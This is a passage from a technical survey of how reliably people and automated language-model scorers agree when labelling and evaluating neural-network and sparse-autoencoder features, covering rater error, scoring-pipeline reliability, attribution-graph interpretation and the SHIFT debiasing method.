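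The researchers measured how often workers were wrong by having them label images from ImageNet, a dataset that already records what each image shows. The 2025 study used five neurons with clear concepts and found an error rate of about 13%. The newer version of the paper, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), used ten neurons with 600 images each and found an error rate of about 23%. Nine workers judged each image in both tests.

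Such errors matter most when a concept is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images contain a lizard, and workers make mistakes on 13% of images of either kind. A worker would correctly select 87 lizard images and wrongly select 1,287 others, so only 6% of the selected images would contain a lizard.

A second worker helps only partly. Both workers will say yes to about 76 of the 100 lizard images (0.87² = 75.7%) and to about 167 of the other 9,900 (0.13² = 1.7%). When both say yes, they are still probably wrong, because the image has only a 76 / (76 + 167) = 31% chance of containing a lizard.

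### Pooling the votes

Oikarinen and colleagues use this reasoning to combine votes. Their method starts from a prior, the probability that the concept is present before anyone has voted, and updates it with Bayes' rule. If a workers say yes and b say no, the formula can be written as:

odds that the concept is present = β / (1 − β) × ((1 − η) / η)^(a − b)

Here β is the prior, η is the workers' error rate, and the odds are the probability that the concept is present divided by the probability that it is absent. For the lizard example, the odds are (0.01 / 0.99) × (0.87 / 0.13)² = 0.45, which again corresponds to a probability of 31%.

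The 2025 study used a 1% prior and two workers per image, while *Beyond Top Activations* used a 5% prior and three workers. The following table applies the formula to priors of 5% and 50%, using the newer error rate of 23%.

| Votes from three workers | Majority vote | Probability with a 5% prior | Probability with a 50% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three yes | Present | 66% | 97% |
| Two yes, one no | Present | 15% | 77% |
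| One yes, two no | Absent | 2% | 23% |
| Three no | Absent | 0.1% | 3% |

If a concept has a 5% prior probability of being present, a two-to-one majority for "present" is wrong 85% of the time. The majority is unreliable because the concept is rare, even though the workers are as careful as they would be with a common one. Rare answers also make κ hard to interpret, as discussed earlier.

The result depends heavily on the prior, and using a single value for every image is crude. A prior of 1% or 5% may be reasonable for a random image, but the sampling method deliberately favoured images that seemed to contain the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore also tried a separate prior for each image, taken from SigLIP's estimate, and this gave more accurate results in their tests. With these priors, however, the same three human votes can produce a pooled answer of "probably present" or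 "probably absent" depending on SigLIP's estimate, so the pooled answers would be a poor choice for testing whether people agree with SigLIP.

### Shared mistakes among workers

The formula also assumes that workers make mistakes independently, but their agreement suggests that they don't. In the newer validation test, the workers' Fleiss' κ was 0.395. If they had independently mislabeled 23% of the images with the concept and 23% of those without it, κ could have been at most (1 − 2 × 0.23)² = 0.29, and that only if half of the images contained the concept. Independent mistakes could bring κ close to 0.395 only if nearly all were of one type, such as overlooking concepts that were present.

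It seems more likely that workers often made the same "mistakes". Some images are harder than others, and some of the dataset's own labels are wrong or ambiguous. If an image shows a lizard but its official label is "rock", careful workers will agree and all be marked wrong. The answer key here comes from the people who labelled the dataset, so it is less reliable than one based on the network's activations.

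When raters make the same mistakes, three matching votes are weaker evidence than the formula implies. Giving each image its own error rate should help, but it did slightly worse than the simple formula in the researchers' tests. Nine votes per image may be too few to estimate how hard each image is.

Three of the paper's authors, who rated more carefully, agreed much better than the workers on a sample of images for the same ten neurons, with a κ of 0.77. This suggests that most of the workers' disagreement came from haste, inattention or unfamiliarity with the concepts, and that the task is fairly clear. But the authors also shared the same training and idea of what counts as a concept being present.

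In the main study, which covered 100 neurons from each of two networks, the workers' κ was only 0.27 for one network and 0.19 for the other. The workers may have been just as careful as in the validation test, because κ can fall without more errors. At a constant error rate of 23%, it falls from 0.29 to 0.13 when the share of images containing the concept drops from half to a tenth. Some of the automatically written explanations were also hard to apply, such as "Undetermined Selectivity", which doesn't describe anything a worker could look for.

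Despite this low agreement, the study could compare methods of writing explanations, because random errors partly cancel out over many images and neurons. In both versions of the paper, Linear Explanations did best on average, but its advantage over some rivals was uncertain when the researchers used only human votes. The correlations between concepts and activations were all low, averaging about 0.2 or less for most methods, probably in part because of worker error.

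### Texts that look right but don't activate the feature

People can also agree about a feature and be wrong because the feature behaves unexpectedly. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) studied how reliably SAE features activate on texts similar to the ones that normally activate them. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 activating texts and had it write 10 similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it.

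Some features that seemed easy to interpret had low sensitivity. Of 1,347 features with high automatic interpretability scores, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on at most a fifth.

One possible explanation was that the language model had written unsuitable texts. To check this, the researchers showed human annotators several texts that activated a feature and one further text, without revealing its source. Annotators rated how closely this text resembled the others.

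| Source of the further text | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Written for this feature, but did not activate it | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable"; one text "unrelated" |
| Real text that activated the feature | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable"; 96% at least "closely related" |
| Written for a different feature | 16 | All "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

The two comparison groups show that the annotators were paying attention and could tell relevant texts from irrelevant ones. The annotators found the generated texts that failed to activate the feature almost as relevant as the real activating texts. But the samples are small, and the difference of four percentage points has a margin of error of about 18 points, so the generated texts could be noticeably less relevant. The check also covers only features with high interpretability scores, which are the easiest for annotators to assess.

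If these annotators had instead predicted whether each text would activate the feature, they would probably have said yes to most of the 62 generated texts. They would have agreed with one another, but every "yes" would have been wrong. They could make this mistake even after reading the examples correctly, because a feature may fire on only some of the texts that fit its apparent concept, for instance when a more specific feature fires on the rest. A feature for mathematics might stay inactive on algebra if the SAE has a separate algebra feature.

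A rater may score low on a prediction task because the rater is careless, the explanation is poor, or the feature has gaps that no short explanation could describe. Mistakes that all raters share may therefore come from a misleading explanation or an irregular feature.

### Five medical experts

Prediction tasks can also show whether specialists can use an explanation. In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) trained SAEs on the numerical representations of medical texts that a search system uses to match questions with documents. A language model then described what each feature responds to, such as texts about bone tissue and bone regeneration.

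Five medical experts each read descriptions of 30 features and one passage per feature, then rated whether the passage would activate the feature, from 1 ("definitely not") to 4 ("definitely yes"). Half of the passages activated their feature. The experts' average rating for each passage had a correlation of 0.81 with whether the passage activated the feature. Predictions based on the average ratings were right for 27 of the 30 passages. The other three passages activated their features, although the average ratings predicted that they would not.

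The averaged ratings also had an AUROC of 0.92. This is the probability that a randomly chosen activating passage has a higher rating than a randomly chosen non-activating one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

These results show that the descriptions were useful to the experts as a group, but averaging hides how well each one did. If five people are each right 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. Five people who each score 90% and always make the same mistakes would do equally well. Two experts would agree on about 63% of passages in the first group and on all of them in the second. The difference matters because anyone who uses these descriptions normally works alone.

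The test was also easier than everyday use. The researchers drew the 30 features from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, out of more than 2,000. In each activating passage, the feature had to be among the 20 strongest, so the experts did not face borderline cases. With only 30 passages, the 95% confidence interval for the 90% accuracy runs from about 73% to 98%.

The even split between activating and non-activating passages also makes the experts' "yes" answers look more reliable than they would be in practice. In the paper's main SAE, only 64 of 3,072 features, about 2%, are active on any one text. The experts made no false positives on 15 non-activating passages, but their actual false-positive rate could still be 5%. At that rate, if they recognised 80% of activating passages, as they did here, only about a quarter of their "yes" answers would be right on randomly chosen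 texts.

### Same predictions, different names

Two people can predict a feature's activations equally well and still describe it differently. In intruder detection, a rater who thinks of "postponement" and one who thinks of "lateness" will both pick the text about painting a fence as the one that doesn't belong. Their answers would match on every question of this kind, so neither would have a reason to reconsider their description.

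To find out whether "lateness" or "postponement" is the better label for a feature, researchers need texts that fit only one of them. For example, "He arrived ten minutes late" describes lateness without a postponement, while "The committee moved the vote from March to May" describes a postponement without lateness. If the feature fires only on the second text, the "postponement" label is better supported.

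Randomly chosen intruders will rarely include such texts. An intruder about tax law, for example, wouldn't reveal that the feature labelled "references to coffee" also fires on "coffin".

Even with well-chosen texts, raters will still name some features differently, because labels such as "start of a sentence" and "word after a full stop" predict the same activations on nearly all ordinary text. Activations also can't show which output words a feature promotes, or whether a poor explanation is due to the explainer or the SAE. Kim and colleagues' experts had to judge whether the explainer or the SAE was responsible with no known correct answers to check against.

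Giving raters a written description of a feature can make their predictions more alike. Bouchacourt and Brison had three small language models predict activations from either a description or examples of texts that activate the feature. The correlation between two models' predictions ranged from 0.49 to 0.83 with descriptions and from 0.17 to 0.56 with examples, depending on the pair of models and the dataset. Predictions were also more accurate with descriptions, so shared errors don't fully explain the extra agreement.

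The same effect seems likely in people, though they may behave differently from small language models. Raters given a description only have to apply it, while raters given examples must first work out what the examples have in common, and may reach different conclusions. High agreement in a prediction task with a supplied label therefore shows that raters understand the label in the same way, but not that they would have chosen it themselves from the evidence.

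## Automated labels and scores compared with human ones

Researchers justify having language models write and grade feature labels by asking a few people to label or rate a small sample of features and comparing their answers with the model's. The two match almost perfectly in some recent studies, but in another, explanations by human experts scored far below automated ones. Neither kind of result means much on its own, because people and automated scorers are both somewhat unreliable.

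### How an automated pipeline works

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes the pipeline behind Delphi, a widely used open-source library. The pipeline runs the model under study on 10 million tokens of text and records where each feature fires. For each feature, an explainer model then reads 40 activating texts, each 32 tokens long, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed, and writes a short description of what the texts have in common.

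The label depends on which texts the explainer sees. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the texts with the strongest activations produces concise labels that miss weaker activations, while using texts from the whole activation range can produce labels that are too vague. For the invented "postponement" feature, the slow oven example might lead the explainer to a label like "words about time and speed".

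The scorer then receives the label and tries to predict where the feature fires. There are three common methods.

| Method | The scorer's task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict how strongly the feature fires on each token | Correlation between predicted and real activations |
| Detection | Decide whether each text activates the feature | Accuracy, or a similar measure |
| Fuzzing | Decide whether the marked tokens in each text fit the label | Accuracy, or a similar measure |

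Given the label "postponement" and the sentence "The judge postponed the hearing again", a scorer using simulation should predict a high value for "postponed" and roughly zero for the other words. In detection, it should say that the sentence matches the label. In fuzzing, it should accept the sentence if "postponed" is marked and reject it if "judge" is marked.

These methods penalise different faults. EleutherAI, which develops Delphi, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, but simulation tends not to penalise this much because it favours labels that cover most of the activating text. Fuzzing can give a high score to a label that names the right tokens but leaves out their context. Detection checks the context but not whether the label picks out the right token. Simulation also costs at least five times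 as much per feature as detection.

### Early comparisons with people

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced simulation in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL and had contractors write and evaluate explanations for comparison. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in *Automated Interpretability* that people preferred higher-scoring explanations, but that GPT-4 was still worse than people at simulating neurons. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement of the 2023 paper, which has the same title, that GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than people did.

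High-scoring explanations that people prefer can still be inaccurate. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested whether neurons fired on all the texts that fitted GPT-4's explanations and on no others. Even the explanations GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates.

Two years later, Paulo and colleagues found that labels written by Llama 3.1 70B and Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored about as well as human ones. They also had people rate how well 81 labels fitted a total of 700 texts, on a scale from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (describes the activating tokens). A label's average human rating had a rank correlation of 0.69 with its fuzzing score, 0.60 with its simulation score and 0.59 with its detection score. The correlation was 0.32 for embedding scores, which measure whether a text-embedding model places the label closer to activating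 texts than to other texts.

Fuzzing's lead over simulation and detection is uncertain. With 81 labels, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.69 runs from about 0.55 to 0.79. The top rating was also meant for labels that describe the activating tokens. Fuzzing tests something close to this, so a different rating scale might have favoured detection.

### High match rates and moderate correlations

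In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three annotators repeat the automated procedure on 30 features. For each feature, the annotators read activating texts, wrote an explanation, and used it to predict which of 15 new texts would activate the feature. GPT-5-mini made the same predictions from a machine-written explanation. The share of correct predictions is the feature's score.

| | Predictions that differed from GPT-5-mini's | Match rate | Correlation between human and automated scores |
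|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 10 of 450 | 97.8% | 0.74 |
| Annotator 2 | 15 of 450 | 96.7% | 0.63 |
| Annotator 3 | 11 of 450 | 97.6% | 0.86 |
| Average | 12 of 450 | 97.3% | 0.74 |

A match rate of 97.3% is compatible with a correlation of 0.74 because the match rate measures agreement on individual predictions, while the correlation measures whether the same features score higher than others. If nearly all features have similar scores, a few different predictions can change their order.

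When a person and GPT-5-mini differ on a text, one of them is right, so their scores for that feature move apart by 1/15. If the 12 differences all fell on different features, the average squared difference between the two scores was (12/30) × (1/15)² = 0.0018. For two sets of scores with the same average and the same standard deviation σ, the correlation is:

r = 1 − (average squared difference) / (2σ²)

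A correlation of 0.74 therefore implies a σ of about 0.06, which is less than one prediction in 15. With a σ of 0.15, the same 12 differences would have given a correlation of 0.96. The correlation was moderate mostly because the features' scores were similar. In the paper's main evaluation, features from these types of SAE scored about 0.92 on average.

The high match rate also shows that people and GPT-5-mini made mostly the same mistakes. If each were right on 92% of texts and their mistakes were independent, they would match on only 85%. To match on 97.3%, both must have been wrong on about 6.7% of texts. A likely cause is that some features fire on texts where nobody would expect it, or stay inactive where everyone would expect them to fire. Bad machine-written labels can't be the cause, because the annotators had written their own explanations.

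Jin and colleagues don't report how often the annotators agreed with one another, but their figures imply a minimum. The annotators worked from the same texts as GPT-5-mini, so two of them could differ only where at least one disagreed with the model. The two who disagreed with it most often did so on 15 and 11 of the 450 predictions, so any two annotators must have agreed on at least 424, or 94%.

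Zeng and colleagues compared people's ratings with GPT-4o's on a five-point scale. Of 100 features, 91 received identical scores, seven received scores one point apart and two received scores two points apart. The paper emphasises that 98% of the scores were within one point of each other, but this is less impressive than the 91%, because unrelated scores would often be that close. GPT-4o's average score for features from the paper's new SAE was 4.44, which would result if, for example, 60% of scores were 5, 28% were 4, 8% were 3 and 4% were 2. Two unrelated sets of scores with that distribution would be within one point of each other 83% of the time but identical only 45% of the time. On these assumptions, 91% identical scores correspond to a κ of 0.84.

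People rarely agree this well with one another on a five-point scale. The paper doesn't report whether the annotators saw GPT-4o's answers before giving their own. If they did, anchoring could account for much of the agreement.

### Automated scores change from run to run

Comparing human judgments with an automated score makes sense only if a second run would give a similar score. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* with SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They changed one part of the pipeline at a time and calculated the intraclass correlation (ICC) between the features' scores. The table gives the ICC for Pythia first and Apertus second.

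| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random draw from the same collection | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Drawing new texts changed simulation and detection scores much more than rewording the explanation, which had little effect. A feature's score could reasonably differ between Wikipedia and computer code, but it should not differ between two random samples from the same collection. By the Spearman-Brown formula, reaching a reliability of 0.80 would require averaging detection scores over 19 draws for Pythia and 53 for Apertus. Gemini Flash did all the scoring, so changing the scorer could add further variation.

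Average scores were much more stable than the scores of individual features. Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of texts. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance in scores and the type of SAE for less than 7%. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that when two papers report different scores for their SAEs, the pipelines may be the cause.

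This is a smaller problem within a single paper if every SAE goes through the same pipeline, because errors in individual scores partly cancel out over hundreds of features, as they do in the human studies with one rating per feature. The errors matter more when someone uses the scores to pick out features. With simulation and detection scoring, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance.

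### High scores without an explanation

A scorer could also be perfectly consistent without using the explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tested simple rules that ignore both the explanation and the words of the text. On Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing results for 500 features of GPT-2, a rule that only counts the marked tokens had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on activating texts and the accuracy on other texts, so guessing gives 0.5.

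The rule works because of how the software builds the test. In activating texts, the software marks only tokens whose activation is at least 30% of the maximum in that text. In non-activating texts, it marks random tokens, basing their number on a count of all active tokens in the activating texts, however weak. The non-activating texts therefore have more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9. Chen built the expected number of marks in non-activating texts into the rule. A version without this information still reached 0.902 on 500 other features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

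Simulation has a similar weakness. In 91% of Neuronpedia's stored activating texts, the strongest activation is exactly in the middle. Predicting an activation only at the middle of every text gives an average correlation of 0.73 with the real activations.

Chen's results don't show that language models take these shortcuts. Neither of the two models in the stored results seemed to use the number of marks. When Chen gave both kinds of text the same pattern of marks, the counting rule's accuracy fell to chance, but that of Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.001. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted activating texts 24 percentage points less often when the middle token had no mark, although those texts may have been harder. Published rankings of features could therefore still be right, but a score of 0.84 is less impressive than it seems, because counting marks gives 0.97.

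Comparisons with people can have the same flaw. If human raters and a model both noticed that the wrong answers have more marks, they would agree with each other and score well, whatever the label was. Chen recommends reporting the score of the best rule that ignores the label next to every score. Researchers can also shuffle the explanations between features. On texts without the position cue, a commercial model called Jev had an average simulation score of 0.33 with the right explanations and 0.01 with shuffled ones, so it must have been using the explanations.

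### The ceiling set by unreliable ratings

Random error in either the human ratings or the automated scores lowers the correlation between them. To see by how much, we can split each into a stable part, which would be the same if researchers repeated the measurement, and an error:

human rating = H + error

automated score = M + error

The reliability R is the share of the variance that comes from the stable part, so the standard deviation of H is √R_human times that of the ratings, and likewise for M. If the errors are independent, they increase the variance of the ratings and scores but not the covariance between them. It follows that:

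observed correlation = true correlation × √(R_human × R_automated)

If one person's ratings have a reliability of 0.5 and the automated scores have a reliability of 0.9, the observed correlation can't be expected to exceed √0.45 = 0.67, even if H and M are perfectly correlated. A reported correlation of 0.60 would therefore be close to the expected maximum. Averaging over more raters raises that maximum. The next table assumes the same reliabilities for one person's ratings and the automated scores.

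| People per feature | Reliability of their average | Highest expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

In *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel automated the task in which people choose which of two images activates a unit in an image network more. Their method picks the image that an image-similarity model rates as more like the unit's activating examples. Its scores correlated at 0.80 with human scores, close to the limit of 0.82 that the researchers estimated from chance variation in the human answers, of which there were about 30 per unit. They then used the method to choose untested units that it predicted would be very easy or very hard for people, and 236 new participants confirmed the predictions.

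Unreliable human ratings don't fully explain every low correlation between automated and human scores. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) compares automated scores with people's ratings of how safe streets look. A single rating had a reliability of only 0.138, which limits the correlation to about 0.37 with one rating per image and 0.78 with ten. The observed correlation was 0.26, about a third of the maximum for the number of ratings the study had, so unreliable ratings explain only part of the low correlation.

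Some studies correct only for human error. *SCRIBE* (2026), which compares automated and human judgments of word meanings, divides its correlations by the square root of the ICC for the average of eight ratings. This treats the automated scores as free of noise, which would be a poor assumption for features. If detection scores had a reliability of 0.18, as van der Ben and colleagues found for repeated draws on Pythia, their correlation with perfect human ratings could be at most 0.42. Paulo and colleagues observed a correlation of 0.59, so their detection scores must have been more reliable, perhaps because they used more texts per feature or a more varied set of features.

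The formula also fails when people and models make the same errors. If both judge the same 15 texts and some of those texts are misleading, their scores will rise and fall together, and the observed correlation can exceed the supposed ceiling.

### Testing whether a model can replace a rater

Because people disagree, a model doesn't have to match them perfectly to be as good as one of them. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 trained raters scored the same 140 samples of second-language speech. On average, one rater's scores had a correlation of about 0.6 with the group's average and 0.4 with another rater's scores. A model whose scores correlated at 0.75 with the group's average would therefore be better than a typical rater. If the study had used only one human rater, the same model's expected correlation with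 that rater would be only about 0.46, and the model would look mediocre.

The alternative annotator test, which Calderon and colleagues proposed in 2025, compares a model with individual raters in this way. For feature ratings, it would work as follows:

1. At least three people and the model rate the same features.
2. The researchers set one person aside. For each feature, they check whether the model or this person is closer to the remaining people. Ties count for both.
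3. They calculate how often the model did at least as well as the person, and how often the person did at least as well as the model. The model wins if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the fact that the model is cheaper and faster.
4. They repeat this for every person and correct for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

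Suppose there are 50 features and ε is 0.15. The model does at least as well as rater A on 40 features (80%), and A does at least as well as the model on 43 (86%). A's lead of 0.06 is smaller than ε, but its standard error is about 0.08, which is too large for the model to win. With the same percentages on 200 features, the standard error would be about 0.04, and the model would probably win. Human checks of 30 to 100 features may therefore be too small to justify replacing people, even when the model does well.

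Jin and colleagues could run a version of this test on their existing data because all three annotators made predictions for the same features. Zeng and colleagues would first have to separate their annotators' scores.

The test is too easy to pass when people barely agree. Chouman and colleagues' nine evaluators gave an average score of about 4 but disagreed about which answers were better. A model that gave every answer a 4 without reading it could pass, because its scores would often be closer to the other evaluators' scores than those of the person set aside. Researchers therefore need to establish that people agree before using the test. Even then, a model that passes may make the same mistakes as the group.

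### When people and scorers disagree

If people approve of an explanation but an automated scorer gives it a low score, the scorer may have misapplied a good explanation, or the people may have been too lenient. Parkhamchuk and Payne found this kind of disagreement in a study they published on the forum LessWrong in 2026.

The reviewers first checked Delphi's explanations for 50 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, and 19 of them (38%) failed at least one of five criteria. Seven were too broad or too narrow. Another seven described the input of features that seemed to be about the model's output. Three were unclear or too long, including one that used 89 words for a pattern the reviewers described in 14. Only two were factually wrong, including "short substrings" for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u". If only factual errors counted, the failure rate would be 4%, so reviewers with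 different criteria could get a very different figure.

Parkhamchuk and Payne compared explanations of 27 features written by human experts, an AI agent and Delphi. The experts used Neuronpedia, tested their own prompts and steered the model. The agent had similar tools. Delphi wrote each explanation in a single step from texts that activated the feature.

| | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
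|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| AI agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

(The post's summary compares 58% for the experts with 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi. But 58% is the experts' detection score, while the other two figures are averages of all three scores.)

Parkhamchuk and Payne think that the experts' explanations were better and that their careful qualifications led the scorer, Claude Haiku 4.5, to make mistakes. They also see the results as weak evidence that messy features limit how well any explanation can score. Such a limit may exist, but it can't explain why the experts scored lower than Delphi, because both described the same features.

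One of their examples strongly suggests that the scorer was wrong. Delphi's explanation for a feature was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% in detection. The expert's explanation covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and it scored 59%. Any text that fits Delphi's explanation also fits the expert's. A scorer that applied both correctly could give the expert's a much lower score only if many of the non-activating texts contained "thus far" or "to date", which is unlikely. The experts were also almost level with Delphi on embedding scores, which don't require a language model to apply the explanation as a rule. This is consistent with the scorer being wrong, but embedding scores are crude, and they correlated only weakly with human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' study.

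In another example, the human standard may instead have been too loose. An expert described a feature as firing on grammatical words used in nonstandard ways. The description scored 30.5% in detection, well below chance, although it had seemed accurate in manual tests. People who test their own explanation choose the test texts themselves, and they can easily see a match between such a vague description and whatever activates the feature.

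To find out whether the scorer or the person who approved the explanation was wrong, researchers could give the explanation to people who haven't seen the feature's dashboard and ask them to predict the feature's activations on the texts that the scorer got wrong. If they predict correctly, the scorer misapplied the explanation. If they make the same mistakes as the scorer, the explanation isn't good enough to predict the feature, and the person who approved it was too lenient.

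As Parkhamchuk and Payne adjusted their agent's instructions, the agent began to write more like Delphi, because that style scored higher. It also rarely used its steering tool, since evidence about a feature's effect on the output didn't raise its scores. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both the agent and Delphi. If accurate qualifications lower a label's score, selecting the highest-scoring labels will remove them.

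## Human judgment in circuit explanations

To explain a circuit, someone has to label many features, decide which belong together and describe what they do as a whole. Two people could differ at any of these steps. No published study seems to have had several people independently explain the same circuit and compared their explanations, so the evidence on how well people agree is indirect.

### Decisions in an attribution graph

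An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model produced its next token on one prompt. Its nodes are mostly active features, and its edges show how strongly one node raises or lowers another. Ameisen and colleagues built such a graph for the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their model completed with "DAG". Software calculates the nodes and edges, but people make several decisions to turn the graph into an explanation.

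Researchers first decide which nodes to keep. A graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so software removes the least influential nodes, using a threshold the researchers set. For one acronym prompt, the default threshold leaves 55 nodes, a looser one 236 and a stricter one 27. The completeness score, which reflects how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for, is 0.70 for the default graph, 0.87 for the larger one and 0.58 for the smaller one. The published diagrams are smaller still. Ameisen and colleagues often leave out nodes they consider necessary but boring, such as features for "this is a math problem", and they don't measure how much of the behaviour the remaining nodes explain.

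The researchers also label the nodes. For abstract features, they may look at the neighbouring nodes as well as the activating texts and promoted words. This is sensible, but it means the labels in a graph are not independent judgments. Researchers can mislabel even simple features. When Ameisen and colleagues studied addition, they mistook a feature that detects a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 for one that detects any sum ending in 5, which would also fire on 7 + 8. They noticed such mistakes because they could plot each feature's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. For most features, nobody can check every relevant input.

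Researchers next decide which features to group into a "supernode", which the diagram shows as a single box. Three features in the acronym graph respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts, and the researchers grouped them because only the initial D matters for this prompt. Their group for Michael Jordan is looser. It includes features for the name "Michael", features for other celebrities, and one feature that responds more strongly to "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan". The paper states that the grouping strategy depends on the analysis, and it leaves readers to judge whether the groups make sense.

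Finally, a researcher decides how to explain the graph. In the acronym graph, the word "National" has little influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that it mainly affects where the model directs its attention, which their method doesn't explain. They describe their accounts as simplified stories. Another researcher might have concluded that the model mostly ignores the word, since the prompt already supplies the N.

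### Replications and automated groupings

Neuronpedia presents replications and extensions of this work by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* supports the method's ability to find interesting structure, but also hints that different sparse models may break a mechanism into different parts. Such work can show that a method gives useful results when other researchers use it, but measuring agreement between people would require them to explain the same graph without seeing one another's answers. Teams that each train their own sparse model don't have the same nodes to label.

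The closest thing to a second human rater is a language model. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* compared feature groups made by people with groups made by GPT-5 mini on 15 graphs, using two tests. In one, a language model read a description of a group and had to pick the one feature description out of ten that belonged to it. In the other, it had to pick the five texts out of ten that activated a feature in the group.

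| Source of the groups | Picking the feature | Picking the texts |
|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, given the 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Random grouping | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The first test favours GPT-5 mini, which grouped the features by their written descriptions. People can also group features by their role in the graph, as with the initial D. People and GPT-5 mini scored equally on the second test, but that doesn't show that they formed the same groups.

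Two annotators' groupings could be compared directly by counting the pairs of features that both put in the same group or both put in different groups. This count would need a correction for chance. People grouped about 34 features per graph, with about five in each group. If the groups were equal in size, about 12% of pairs would be in the same group, and two random groupings would agree on 0.12² + 0.88² = 79% of pairs.

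*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) uses rules to group features by how they respond to a small set of test prompts. Anyone who uses the same rules and prompts should get much the same groups, but choosing the rules and prompts still takes judgment.

Time is one likely reason for the lack of human comparisons. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* estimates that fully annotating one graph takes a researcher one to two hours.

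### Crowdworker ratings of features in circuits

In an earlier study, *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) collected ratings of the individual parts of circuits. They found the circuits in the small language model Pythia-70M by estimating how much each feature affected the output. One circuit makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The athlete that the managers like *does*". The other belongs to a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies. Crowdworkers described features and neurons and rated their interpretability from 0 to 100.

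| Source | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| 30 most influential, verb agreement | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| 30 most influential, professions | 36.0 | 81.5 |

As in most rating studies of single features, the paper gives average scores but no measure of agreement between raters.

Marks and colleagues recruited their crowdworkers from the Slack channel of ARENA, whose members are machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety. They acknowledge that this choice influenced the results and that a random sample of people would probably have varied more.

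A shared background can also lead annotators to make the same mistakes. The annotators often named a topic, such as "text about politics", and overlooked grammatical patterns, such as "plural nouns". This matters most for the verb circuit, in which many features track whether a noun is singular or plural. Annotators who looked only for a topic could have agreed that such a feature was unclear, although its role in the circuit was simple.

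### Using human judgment to edit a model

Marks and colleagues also used human judgments to change a model. Their procedure, SHIFT, is meant for classifiers that rely on the wrong information. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. The classifier could therefore succeed by detecting gender. SHIFT then has four steps:

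1. Find the circuit of features that the classifier relies on.
2. Have a person inspect each feature and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Switch off the features judged irrelevant.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same data.

The circuit had 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant. For example, they removed a feature that responded to female-related words in biographies of women and that promoted "husband" and "née", but kept one that responded to "RN" and "nurse". They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

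| Classifier | Correct profession | Prediction matches gender | Correct in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed by human judgment | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The last row shows the results of removing the features that contributed most to predicting gender in the balanced data. Removing features chosen by human judgment, without this information, worked as well on average and better for the worst-performing group. This is stronger evidence for the judgments than a high interpretability rating, because it tests whether they improve a classifier.

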